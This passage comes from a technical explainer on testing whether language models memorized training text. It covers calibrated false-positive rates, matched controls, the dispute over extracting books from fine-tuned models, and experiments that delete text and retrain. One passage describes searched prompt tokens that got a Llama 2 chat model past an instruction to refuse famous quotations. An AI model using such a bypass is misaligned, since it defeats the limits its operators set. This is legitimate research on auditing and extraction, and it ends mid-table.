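The strict target of 0.1% follows a convention from membership inference. In their paper on LiRA, Carlini and colleagues judge a test by the share of members it identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. They argue that a test's average accuracy does not show whether it can identify any member with confidence. Cooper and colleagues keep the false-positive rate in the same range because researchers in the field regard a false claim of memorization as worse than a missed one.

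### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on the scores being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. If the candidate is a non-member and the controls are well matched to it, its score is exchangeable with theirs. It is then equally likely to hold any of the 5,001 ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top five is 5/5,001.

This argument holds for any score distribution, so the test doesn't need to fit a curve as LiRA does. Ties don't invalidate the test either, because the p-value counts a tied control against the candidate, which can only reduce the number of claims.

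The researcher has to fix the target and the whole scoring procedure before looking at any scores. Someone who tries 20 prompt styles and reports the one that gives the candidate its best rank has run 20 tests, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2%.

### An average over draws of the controls

The certified rate of 0.1% is an average over all the control samples that the researcher might have drawn. The threshold is the fifth-highest control score, so a different sample of 5,000 controls would give a different threshold. Each threshold has its own true false-positive rate, which is the share of all non-members of the same kind as the controls that score above it. Measuring this share exactly would require scoring all of those non-members.

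If the controls are independent random draws, its distribution is nevertheless known. For any one control, take the share of all non-members that score higher. Because the control is a random draw, this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The true rate at the threshold is the fifth-smallest of 5,000 such numbers, and it follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. With the K-th highest of N controls as the threshold, the distribution is

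true false-positive rate ~ Beta(K, N − K + 1)

For K = 5 and N = 5,000 this is Beta(5, 4,996), with a mean of 5/5,001. The true rate falls between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of control samples. The table compares this threshold with the strictest one available, the highest control score.

| | Fifth-highest control | Highest control |
|---|---|---|
| Certified (average) rate | 0.100% | 0.020% |
| Samples in which the true rate is no higher than that | 56% | 63% |
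| Limit that holds in 90% of samples | 0.16% | 0.046% |

An expert witness who set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score could not say with confidence that its false-positive rate was at most 0.1%, because that is true for only 56% of samples of controls. The witness could say with 95% confidence that the rate was at most 0.18%. Setting the threshold at the highest control score gives a lower rate, but it is less certain in relative terms because it depends on a single extreme score.

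The Beta distribution depends only on K and N, so a researcher can work out these limits before collecting any text. The derivation assumes that no two scores tie, but top-k sampling creates ties by giving many passages a probability of exactly zero. Cooper and colleagues prove that the limits still hold when the ties lie well below the threshold, as the ties in their experiment did.

### The Wikipedia experiment

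Cooper and colleagues applied the test in the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B described earlier. They used the 5,000 members, drawn at random from entries dated 2021 to 2023, as candidates and the 5,000 later passages, from entries dated 2024, as controls.

Greedy decoding gives only a match or a miss, so there is no threshold to adjust. At 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the members, against a false-positive floor of 1.84%. At 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74%, against a floor of 0.04%. Like the p-value, the floor is calculated by adding one to both the number of reproduced controls and the total number of controls. The 91 controls reproduced at 10 tokens therefore give 92/5,001, or 1.84%, and the single control reproduced at 50 tokens gives 2/5,001, or 0.04%.

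Cooper and colleagues also varied the suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens. At one token, the model reproduced 65% of the members and 58% of the controls. The gap was widest at about three tokens, where it reached 10 percentage points, but a test using that length would wrongly flag about 22% of non-members.

The meaning of the floor is less clear at short lengths. Cooper and colleagues note that nearly every continuation of one or two tokens probably occurs somewhere in older text, so almost no control of that length is strictly a non-member. The same is probably true of some 10-token suffixes, since biographies and species entries on Wikipedia share a lot of stock wording. The model may therefore have learned some of the 91 reproduced controls from other articles rather than guessed them. Either way, a 10-token match is weak evidence that the model trained on the article in question.

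Cooper applies this standard in his critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of fine-tuned commercial models that reports coverage of up to 85–90% for some books. The study counts any run of five or more words that a book shares with the models' outputs. It pools matches from 100 outputs per excerpt, so a book of 300 excerpts is compared with 30,000 outputs, which contain about 100 times as much text as the book. The study did not repeat the procedure on books outside the training data, so readers cannot tell how much coverage a book would reach without memorization.

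### Scores that can take any value

Sampling probabilities give finer scores than greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues computed each suffix's generation probability under top-k sampling with k = 40 and took the fifth-highest control as the threshold. They then calculated a calibrated memorization rate:

calibrated rate = share of members above the threshold − certified false-positive rate

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
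|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Members above the threshold | 1.16% | 2.74% |
| Calibrated rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Among 5,000 control passages, a few have 10-token continuations that the model is almost certain to produce, such as the end of a stock phrase. A training passage therefore needs a probability above 95% to beat the fifth-highest control. At 50 tokens, almost no control has more than a negligible probability, and about 90% have a probability of exactly zero, so a training passage can pass with a probability of one in 100,000. The test therefore detects more memorization with the longer suffix, although the model reproduces that suffix far less often.

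A longer suffix can also provide stronger evidence. Cooper and colleagues measure strength by the margin, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the score to the threshold. The score is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the margin can be at most 0.02 at 10 tokens and about 5 at 50 tokens. Every 10-token match therefore scores close to the level that some controls reach, however certain the model is.

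The rate is a difference between two group averages, so it does not identify which of the passing members the model memorized. It is also a minimum for the group, because a memorized passage can score below the threshold. Many studies use a fixed cut-off instead. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off of 0.1% and counted 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences as extractable verbatim from the same model. The calibrated threshold, 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, is about 110 times lower, so it also includes passages that hardly anyone would obtain by prompting. At that probability, it takes about 336,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing at least one exact copy.

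The test can also compare models of different sizes. Larger models are better at predicting all text, so a higher rate of reproduction does not by itself mean more memorization. Here each model gets its own threshold from the same controls, which offsets its general skill. Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes on 50-token suffixes, this time sampling from the whole vocabulary:

| Target false-positive rate | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
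|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

The calibrated rate rises with model size at the looser targets. At the 0.1% target, the difference between the two larger models is 0.02 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.35, so the data do not show which of them memorized more.

The mathematics of the test is well established, since the proof follows earlier work on conformal prediction, a general method for calibrating predictions by rank. The Wikipedia figures come from one preprint about one family of models, and as of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. Cooper's critique of the book study supports the same standard, but Cooper is also the preprint's lead author. Other researchers could repeat the experiment, because the training data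 and the team's code are public.

### Controls that contain training text

A passage dated after the training cutoff can still contain older text that was in the training data, as twelve of the 5,000 controls from 2024 did. Two of the twelve had the highest scores of all the controls, and Cooper and colleagues found the other ten in an exhaustive check aided by AI agents.

A contaminated control can raise the threshold because the model may have memorized it. The effect is largest at the strictest level, 0.02%, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold. At that level, the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes was 0.44% with all 5,000 controls and 3.06% without the twelve contaminated ones. Contamination in 0.24% of the controls therefore made the test miss about six-sevenths of the memorization it could otherwise detect. Ten of the twelve were at the top of the ranking, so the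 fifth-highest score probably also came from a contaminated control, which would make the rate of 2.64% too low.

This error protects the developer because it leads to fewer claims of memorization. Removing controls can introduce the opposite error. Researchers look most closely at the highest-scoring controls, because those set the threshold. If they mistake a predictable new passage for an old one and discard it, the threshold falls and the false-positive rate rises above the certified level. They should therefore remove a control only after finding its earlier source. If the training data are secret, finding that source shows only that the model probably trained on the text. Near-duplicates cause a similar dispute in experiments that delete text from a model's training data.

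### Controls that are too different

If the control texts are harder to predict than the candidate text would be for a model that had never seen it, the threshold is too low and too many texts that were not in the training data pass it. Cooper and colleagues explain this risk but do not measure it.

Their own experiment has the same problem, because the candidates and the controls come from different years. On WikiMIA, where the gap was at least six years, the date alone accounted for much of the apparent success of membership tests. Here the two periods are adjacent, so the difference is probably smaller. But articles from 2024 still contain names and events that are absent from the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff, which lowers their scores.

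At 50 tokens, 2.74% of the members passed at a certified rate of 0.1%. For predictability to explain all of these passes, non-members from 2021 to 2023 would have to pass 27 times as often as those from 2024. For the 10-token greedy result, a factor of about four would be enough. A moderate mismatch between the two periods could therefore explain the 10-token result but not the 50-token one. A researcher could also test for a mismatch directly by checking whether a classifier trained on the text alone can tell candidates from controls, as Wang and colleagues did for their matched groups.

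Controls that match the disputed passages well on average can still be a poor match for one of them. Suppose that 4% of Wikipedia entries follow a rigid template, and that the test flags 2.5% of the non-members among them but no other non-members. The average false-positive rate is 0.1%, as certified, but the rate for template entries is 2.5%. Taking all the controls from entries with the same template fixes this. Likewise, the test protects against a false claim about a loop only if the controls are loops too, and a random sample of Wikipedia passages contains hardly any.

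In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that older membership tests on machine-learning models often misclassify records as training data when they only closely resemble it. They imagine an auditor who uses such a test to persuade a court that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could discredit the auditor by showing how often the test is wrong about records similar to the disputed one. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can detect that a model memorized a group of similar records, but cannot reliably identify which of them it trained on.

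Sometimes no close match exists. For example, models have almost certainly trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A researcher could use recent detective fiction by other authors, but this tests a looser null hypothesis, and the researcher should say so. For books by living authors, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author, which gives a threshold but no certified false-positive rate.

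### Testing many passages at once

The certified rate applies to one candidate that the researcher did not choose for its score. A publisher is more likely to score its whole archive and present the highest-scoring article in court.

Suppose the archive holds 5,000 articles and the model trained on none of them. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the publisher should expect about five false claims. The publisher avoids false claims only if the five highest scores among all 10,000 texts belong to controls. This happens about once in 32 cases, so the chance of at least one false claim, which statisticians call the familywise error rate, is about 97%.

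The Bonferroni correction limits this rate by dividing it among the candidates. To keep it at 5% for 5,000 candidates, each candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.001%. With 5,000 controls no p-value can be lower than 0.02%, so nothing would pass. Cooper and colleagues calculate what the correction requires:

| Familywise error rate | Most candidates that 5,000 controls allow | Controls needed for 5,000 candidates |
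|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | about 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | about 5 million |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each position its own limit:

limit for position r = r × target false discovery rate ÷ number of candidates

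The researcher finds the last position at which the p-value is within its limit and claims memorization for that candidate and all before it. With 5,000 candidates and a target of 5%, the limit is 0.001% at the first position, the same as Bonferroni's, but it rises to 0.02% at the 20th and 0.1% at the 100th. The lowest possible p-value with 5,000 controls is 0.02%, so the researcher can claim memorization if 20 candidates outscore every control.

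Cooper and colleagues describe this procedure but did not run it. Their published rates allow a rough calculation for the 32-billion-parameter model with sampling from the whole vocabulary. About 189 of the 5,000 candidates had a p-value of 0.08% or lower, which is below the limit of 0.19% at position 189. A researcher who did not know that the candidates were members could therefore have claimed memorization for at least those 189, with at most 5% of the claims expected to be false. Under the Bonferroni correction, the researcher could not have claimed memorization for any candidate.

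Every candidate is compared with the same controls, so the p-values are not independent. If the controls happen to score low, all the p-values fall together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into a single test of a whole collection. A publisher therefore could not use the method to argue that at least some of its archive was in the training data.

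Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid because the dependence among the p-values is harmless. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the formal condition, which is roughly that a higher p-value for one non-member must never make high p-values for the other candidates less likely. The proof also requires that scores have no ties and that non-member candidates be independent of one another and of the controls. Overlapping passages from one article are not independent. Sampling from the whole vocabulary avoids ties in practice, but top-k sampling produces many, which the researcher would have to break at random.

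*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that researchers can add to existing membership tests. The method limits the false discovery rate, which most earlier tests do not.

The distinction between the two rates matters most when members are rare. Suppose that only 50 of the publisher's 5,000 articles were in the training data, and that the test performs as it did for 50-token suffixes under top-k sampling. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag one or two of the 50 members and about five of the 4,950 non-members, so more than three-quarters of the flagged articles would be non-members. Benjamini–Hochberg would usually flag no articles, because so few would outscore every control.

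## When the prompt supplies the text

A prompt can supply the text it is meant to extract. It may quote the passage or include its most distinctive words, or an automated search may have changed the prompt repeatedly until the model produced the passage. In these cases, even a long, unpredictable match may come from the prompt rather than from training.

### Asking a model to repeat a passage

Cooper and colleagues tested the extreme case on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them word for word. They did this for 3,000 members (entries in the training data) and 3,000 non-members (entries that appeared after the training cutoff), using greedy decoding and counting a single wrong character as a failure.

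The model reproduced 70.1% of the members and 70.6% of the non-members. With 3,000 passages in each group, the uncertainty is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the two rates are indistinguishable. A researcher who tested only the members could have reported that 70% of them were extractable.

A success is 0.99 times as likely for a member as for a non-member (0.701/0.706). If a passage had a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a success lowers that to 49.8%. The model may still have memorized some of these passages, but the test cannot detect this because the instruction lets the model succeed without memorization.

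Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem in their study of GPT-2. They found no simple definition of extraction that excluded prompts supplying the text, so they disallowed those prompts. The matched controls described earlier make such a ban unnecessary.

### Requiring a prompt shorter than the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, limit the length of the prompt instead. They define a score for a target text:

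adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the target ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

The model must produce the target exactly, with greedy decoding. The ratio is the number of tokens in the target divided by the number in the prompt, so a 5-token prompt that produces a 20-token sentence gives a ratio of 4. A training text counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which was 1 in the experiments.

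The argument for the ratio is that a short prompt cannot hold all of a longer text it recovers, so the model's weights must hold the rest. The ratio also works on models that refuse to output what they have memorized. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but it produced the quotation when the prompt included a few extra tokens found by a search.

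Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the search starts from random tokens and changes them step by step to make the target more likely. It tries shorter prompts after a success and longer ones after a failure. The prompt it finds may not be the shortest, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the method on four kinds of text, using Pythia models:

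| Text | In the training data | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random token strings, 3 to 17 tokens long | No | None |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023 | No | None |
| Wikipedia sentences | Yes | Some |
| Famous quotations | Yes | Almost half (Pythia 1.4B) |

They conclude that the method seems robust against false positives. They set aside prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a very long output from a short instruction, because they are mainly interested in creative works.

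The random strings were a weak check because they were almost certain to pass. Each prompt has only one greedy output, and Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. At most one random string in 50,000 can therefore have a shorter prompt, however good the search is. This limit does not rule out shorter prompts for English sentences, which are far more predictable than random strings, so the news sentences were the real test.

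### A new quotation that also passed

Cooper and colleagues ran a similar search on Llama 2 13B. They first tried the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing every shot you don't take. A 14-token prompt produced its 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff. A 22-token prompt produced its 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05, so a text the model had never trained on also passed.

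However, Cooper and colleagues had changed the condition for success. The original code stops when the model ranks every target token first, given the true tokens before it. In 11 of their 16 runs, a prompt that met this condition did not produce the target when the model generated text freely, because tiny numerical differences changed a token. They therefore required only that the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities be at least 0.9.

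An average of 0.9 over 23 tokens is a loose requirement, because it allows a total probability as low as 9% and does not require each token to rank first. The Brunson prompt may therefore fail the original definition, which requires greedy decoding to produce the exact text. The check provides only one counterexample to a modified test, with a ratio barely above 1, and gives no false-positive rate. It still shows that, without controls, a ratio slightly above 1 should not count as evidence of training.

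The Brunson prompt looks like gibberish, but it contains about half of the sentence's 19 words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". The Gretzky prompt shares no content words with its target. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, though they have not validated it:

adjusted ratio = tokens in the target ÷ (tokens in the prompt + λ × reused tokens)

λ sets the penalty for each reused token. If the Brunson prompt reuses ten tokens and λ is 0.5, its ratio falls to 23/27, or 0.85, while the Gretzky prompt's stays at 1.21.

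Even a prompt with no overlap can carry a lot of information that the ratio misses, because the ratio counts all tokens as equal. A token chosen freely from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits, whereas a token of ordinary prose has a surprisal of about 3 bits. The Gretzky prompt can therefore carry up to 210 bits, about four times the 51 bits that a typical 17-token sentence requires. The true amount is lower because a model cannot decode a prompt with perfect efficiency, but nobody knows how much lower. The information argument applies to bits, so a ratio of token counts can exceed 1 without satisfying it.

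One stricter threshold that Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest is the compression that another model, never trained on the target, achieves on it. At 3 bits per token of prose and 15 bits per token of prompt, that threshold would be about 5. Neither sports quotation comes close, but one of their other examples passes easily, with a ratio of about 11. After a fixed request for a famous quotation, two tokens found by search were enough for the chat model to produce a particular 16-word quotation, which is roughly 22 tokens long.

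### Prompting with plot summaries

A prompt can also give away a text in plain English. In the study of books that Cooper criticizes, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, prompt models with plot summaries. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Divide each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o describes each excerpt in half as many words, naming the characters and keeping the order of the sentences.
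2. Fine-tune GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into the original text, using books other than the one under test.
3. Give the fine-tuned model the summaries of the test book and sample 100 outputs for each.
4. Find every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book.
5. Remove from each run any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and keep what is left if it still has at least five words.

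Coverage is then the share of the book's words in at least one remaining run. The trimming in the last step is necessary because the summaries often contain exact phrases from the book, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The study tested 81 books on the three models. Average coverage was 35% for models fine-tuned on other books by the same author, and 49% for models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on 32 other authors. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7%, and none of its matching runs was longer than 26 words. The longest run from a fine-tuned model was more than 460 words.

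Coverage was also higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between a book's average coverage and its number of ratings on Goodreads. Memorization would explain this, because popular books appear more often in training data. Popular novels may also use plainer language, which would make short matches more likely.

### The dispute over short matches

Cooper objects first to the five-word minimum, which is far below the usual 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Other counting rules also raise coverage. "Don't" counts as two words, and if a phrase occurs six times in a book, one match in one output marks all six places as covered. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its own excerpt.

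His other main objection is that trimming catches only exact copying from the prompt. He invents a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night "to go down to the marsh". If the book has "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", a model could write the same eight words by following the summary, with only "and" and "went" being new. But the summary and the book share at most four words in a row, so trimming removes nothing and all eight words count as memorized. For GPT-4o, the released code instructs the model to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail, which makes this more likely.

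Liu and colleagues ran an experiment to show that expanding summaries does not by itself produce high coverage. They fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4%, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. They interpret the lack of long runs as a sign of almost no extraction. Cooper replies that 19.4% coverage should not be treated as negligible in a control if it would be reported as a fifth of a book in the main results. He adds that training on real novels may make a model better at turning a summary into a novelist's wording, whether or not it has memorized the book.

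Some long matches still occurred with the machine-written stories. After the same fine-tuning, Gemini produced 64 consecutive words from the novel and DeepSeek produced 90.

### Further evidence from the book study

Liu and colleagues do not seem to have replied to Cooper directly, but what appears to be a later version of the paper he criticized contains three analyses relevant to the dispute.

One divides the covered words by the length of the longest run that contains them:

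| Length of run | Fine-tuned on the same author | Fine-tuned on Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic matches. The table better supports Cooper's objection, because more than three-quarters of the covered words lie only in runs of five to nine words. In the Murakami experiment, coverage averages 49%, so runs of at least 50 words make up less than 3% of a typical book.

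In another analysis, Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Average coverage was 0.9% when they compared a book directly with an unrelated one, and 11.1% when they compared it with the fine-tuned models' outputs for the unrelated book. Most of this increase probably comes from the large number of outputs.

The main averages of 35% and 49% are well above 11.1%, so common phrases alone cannot explain them. But the unrelated outputs came from summaries of other books, so this comparison does not measure how many matches come from having the right summary. GPT-4o without fine-tuning received the right summaries and averaged only 7%, which suggests that the summaries alone produce few matches. However, fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a fine-tuned model might produce a different number of matches from the same summaries.

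The third analysis tests for leakage more directly. On average, the summaries contained 20% of an excerpt's content words and 57% of its proper nouns. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlation between measures of this overlap and the longest matching run never exceeded 0.09 in either direction, so leakage is an unlikely cause of the long runs. This does not rule out leakage as a cause of the short ones, because an excerpt's longest run does not show how many five-word matches it produced. If nearly every summary supplied enough words for a few short matches, the correlation could still be close to zero.

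### The long matches that remain

Cooper accepts the long runs from single outputs as genuine extraction. He calls it effectively impossible for a model to assemble a 200-word run from the words of a summary.

DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay from *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. The summary in the prompt mentioned a paper bag, *Wuthering Heights* and cold showers, which all appear in the output. But the output also contained Didion's sentence about Waterloo, Eton, Napoleon and cricket, none of which the summary mentioned.

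The runs of at least 50 words therefore remain good evidence of memorization by Cooper's standard. They are concentrated in a few books. GPT-4o's runs cover 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and Gemini's cover 42% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. These figures are lower than the models' headline coverage of the same books (79% to 92%), but they do not depend on five-word matches.

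It is less certain whether the models trained on the complete books. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest runs from each book. They found no exact copy of about 90% of the runs longer than 150 words, but when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% were missing. Most of the long runs were therefore available on the web in nearly the same form.

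### Measuring the information in a prompt

Counting shared words is a poor measure of what a prompt gives away, because some words carry far more surprisal than others and a paraphrase can reveal a sentence without sharing any of its words. A difference in surprisal is a better measure:

bits supplied by the prompt = surprisal without the prompt − surprisal with the prompt

Both surprisals must come from a model that did not train on the passage. The table uses invented values for a 50-token passage whose surprisal is 160 bits when the prompt names only the author. In each case, the tested model assigns the passage a surprisal of 0.5 bits given the prompt.

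| Prompt | Surprisal without exposure | Bits supplied by the prompt | Bits left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preceding 50 tokens | 150 | 10 | 149.5 |
| A detailed summary | 110 | 50 | 109.5 |
| The passage itself, to be repeated | 0.5 | 159.5 | 0 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the last column, not the third. A summary can supply 50 bits of a long passage and still leave far too many for general predictability to explain a match. For a short phrase, the same kind of summary may leave almost none. If it leaves 7 bits, a model without exposure to the phrase produces it about once in 128 outputs, so the chance of at least one match in 100 outputs is 54%.

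This method does not work for prompts found by an automated search. The search adapts the prompt to one model, and the same tokens may be noise to a second model, so the prompt would seem to supply nothing. It is safer to assume that the prompt carries as many bits as its length allows, about 15 per token for Llama 2. In the bound that Zhang and colleagues propose for extraction, this means counting every prompt of that length as one the researcher tried. Two searched tokens could then account for at most 30 bits of a 150-bit passage, and ten could account for all of it.

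For plot summaries, the second model would need the same fine-tuning and the same skill at expanding a summary, which is hard to arrange for a commercial system. The commercial system's token probabilities may not be available either. Cooper found that the study lacked a control that ran the same procedure on books published after the model's training. That control would need neither a second model nor token probabilities.

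## Verbatim completion of text removed from training

A direct way to test whether a match depends on exposure is to delete the matched text from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the prompt. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Although they had deleted every exact copy, the retrained models still completed 40% or more of the deleted passages word for word. Whether this makes a match weak evidence of training depends on what remained in the data after the deletion.

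### When two texts count as the same

To delete a text from billions of tokens, a program needs a rule for recognizing it. The usual rule compares n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues count a sequence as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the dataset.

Suppose the training data contain "The ferry left Dover before everyone had woken up." and the sequence to check is "The ferry left Dover before anyone had woken up." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the longest run the sentences share is their first five tokens. The checked sentence is therefore a member for n = 5 and a non-member for n = 6, although most readers would call it the same sentence with one word changed.

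Developers use similar rules to report whether test questions leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Any choice of n causes errors. If n is small, two texts can match because they share a stock phrase, and if n is large, a copy is missed when a few words differ. Preventing any match with a copied 50-token passage requires changing at least one token if n is 50, two if n is 20 and ten if n is 5.

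N-gram matching also misses translations, most paraphrases and text with altered capitals, because changing the capitals changes how the tokenizer divides the text. According to the slides for a talk on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, faster search methods such as MinHash still rely on n-gram overlap. Comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

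### Removing passages and training again

The removal experiment had four steps:

1. Liu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The models had 304 million, 774 million, 1.6 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and kept the passage if greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813.
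3. They deleted every stretch of training text that shared an n-gram with one of these passages, using n = 50, 20, 10 or 5. With n = 50, this removes only exact copies.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts.

The table shows the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, which had completed 151,598 passages before the deletion.

| Filter | Training text deleted | Passages still completed |
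|---|---|---|
| n = 50 (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| n = 20 | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| n = 10 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| n = 5 | 31% | 1.1% |

The other sizes gave similar results, from 40.1% to 47.9% with the exact filter and from 1.0% to 1.8% with the strictest one. The strictest filter deleted nearly a third of the training text, presumably because five-token runs from the passages also occur in many unrelated documents.

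The 40% is a share of passages that a model had already reproduced, so it does not apply to text in general. All the passages were also openings of web pages, where headers and standard site text are common.

Longer passages did not reduce the share completed. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100-token passages, which required the model to produce a 50-token suffix, the usual length in extraction studies. After exact deletion, the retrained model completed 43.4% of them. The share fell to 14.2% when the filter also removed text that shared any 50 consecutive tokens with a passage, and to 0.8% when it removed text that shared any 10.

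They also repeated the training with the exact filter, for five runs in all. Each model completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the deleted 50-token passages, but only 22.6% were completed by all five. The training data seem to determine roughly how many passages a model can still complete, while chance in the training process affects which ones. One retrained model is therefore an unreliable baseline for a single disputed passage, which is why counterfactual memorization averages over many models.

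*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the exact-removal experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose 1,000 passages that an existing version of the model had completed and removed all verbatim copies from the training data. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. One possible reason this share is higher than in Liu and colleagues' experiment is that Bordt and Pawelczyk removed only a sample of the reproducible passages, whereas Liu and colleagues removed every one they had found. Sampling leaves more close variants in the data, such as the same genealogy advertisement with a different surname. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model also trained on about six times as much text.

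### What the retrained models completed

The passages that remained after exact deletion included widely quoted texts, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and standard site text. On one genealogy site, for example, every page has the same sentence about a community maintaining a surname's family history, with only the surname changed. After stricter filtering, the remaining passages were increasingly lists and repetitive text. With n = 5, they included the ten times table, an alphabetical index and a repeated heading.

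Liu and colleagues looked for the source of these completions by searching the training data for passages that differed by fewer than 20 token edits. Because the search took a lot of computation, they ran it for only six passages, two for each of the three weaker filters. They found near-copies of all six. One surviving copy of the Sixth Amendment replaced the words "speedy and public" with an ellipsis and another left out a comma, and either change is enough for an exact filter to miss the passage.

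They report no case of "creative generalization", meaning a completion that goes beyond reconstructing neighbouring text or continuing a recognizable pattern. Six passages are a small sample for that conclusion. Even if 39% of the passages in a pool had no close relative, six drawn at random would all have one about 5% of the time. The larger samples that Liu and colleagues print support the conclusion, since nearly all of the passages are recognizable templates, quotations or lists.

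To measure the shift towards patterns, they checked how often two other models completed the same passages: OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and a model they had trained on a separate part of the same web collection. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether each completion continued a simple pattern. All three measures rose as the filter became stricter.

However, agreement between models is weak evidence of a pattern, because both may have trained on the same popular text. For instance, one of the examples that Liu and colleagues gave Gemini was the well-known internet joke that begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". They labelled it as *not* a simple pattern, even though GPT-2 XL continued it exactly as their own models did, misspellings included. No rule of English leads to those particular misspellings, so GPT-2 XL had very probably trained on the joke too.

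Even the 1.1% left after the strictest filter is not all guesswork. One of these completions continues a numbered list of US presidents with the dates of their terms. The prompt makes the format predictable, but not the dates, so the model must have learned them from other text about the presidents rather than from the list itself.

### Adding altered copies

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make a model complete a text by training it only on damaged versions. They used Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The three main targets were an excerpt from a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and an excerpt from a Google blog post about its Willow quantum chip. Each was about 250 tokens long, too recent to have been in Gemma 2's training data and very unlikely to have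 been in Qwen 2.5's.

For each target, they made 2,000 altered copies and fine-tuned the model on them. The table shows the alterations applied to the ferry sentence, where each dot stands for a random token.

| Alteration | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments padded with random tokens | "The ferry left · · · · · · ·" | Mostly failed with 25-token fragments; some models succeeded with 100-token ones |
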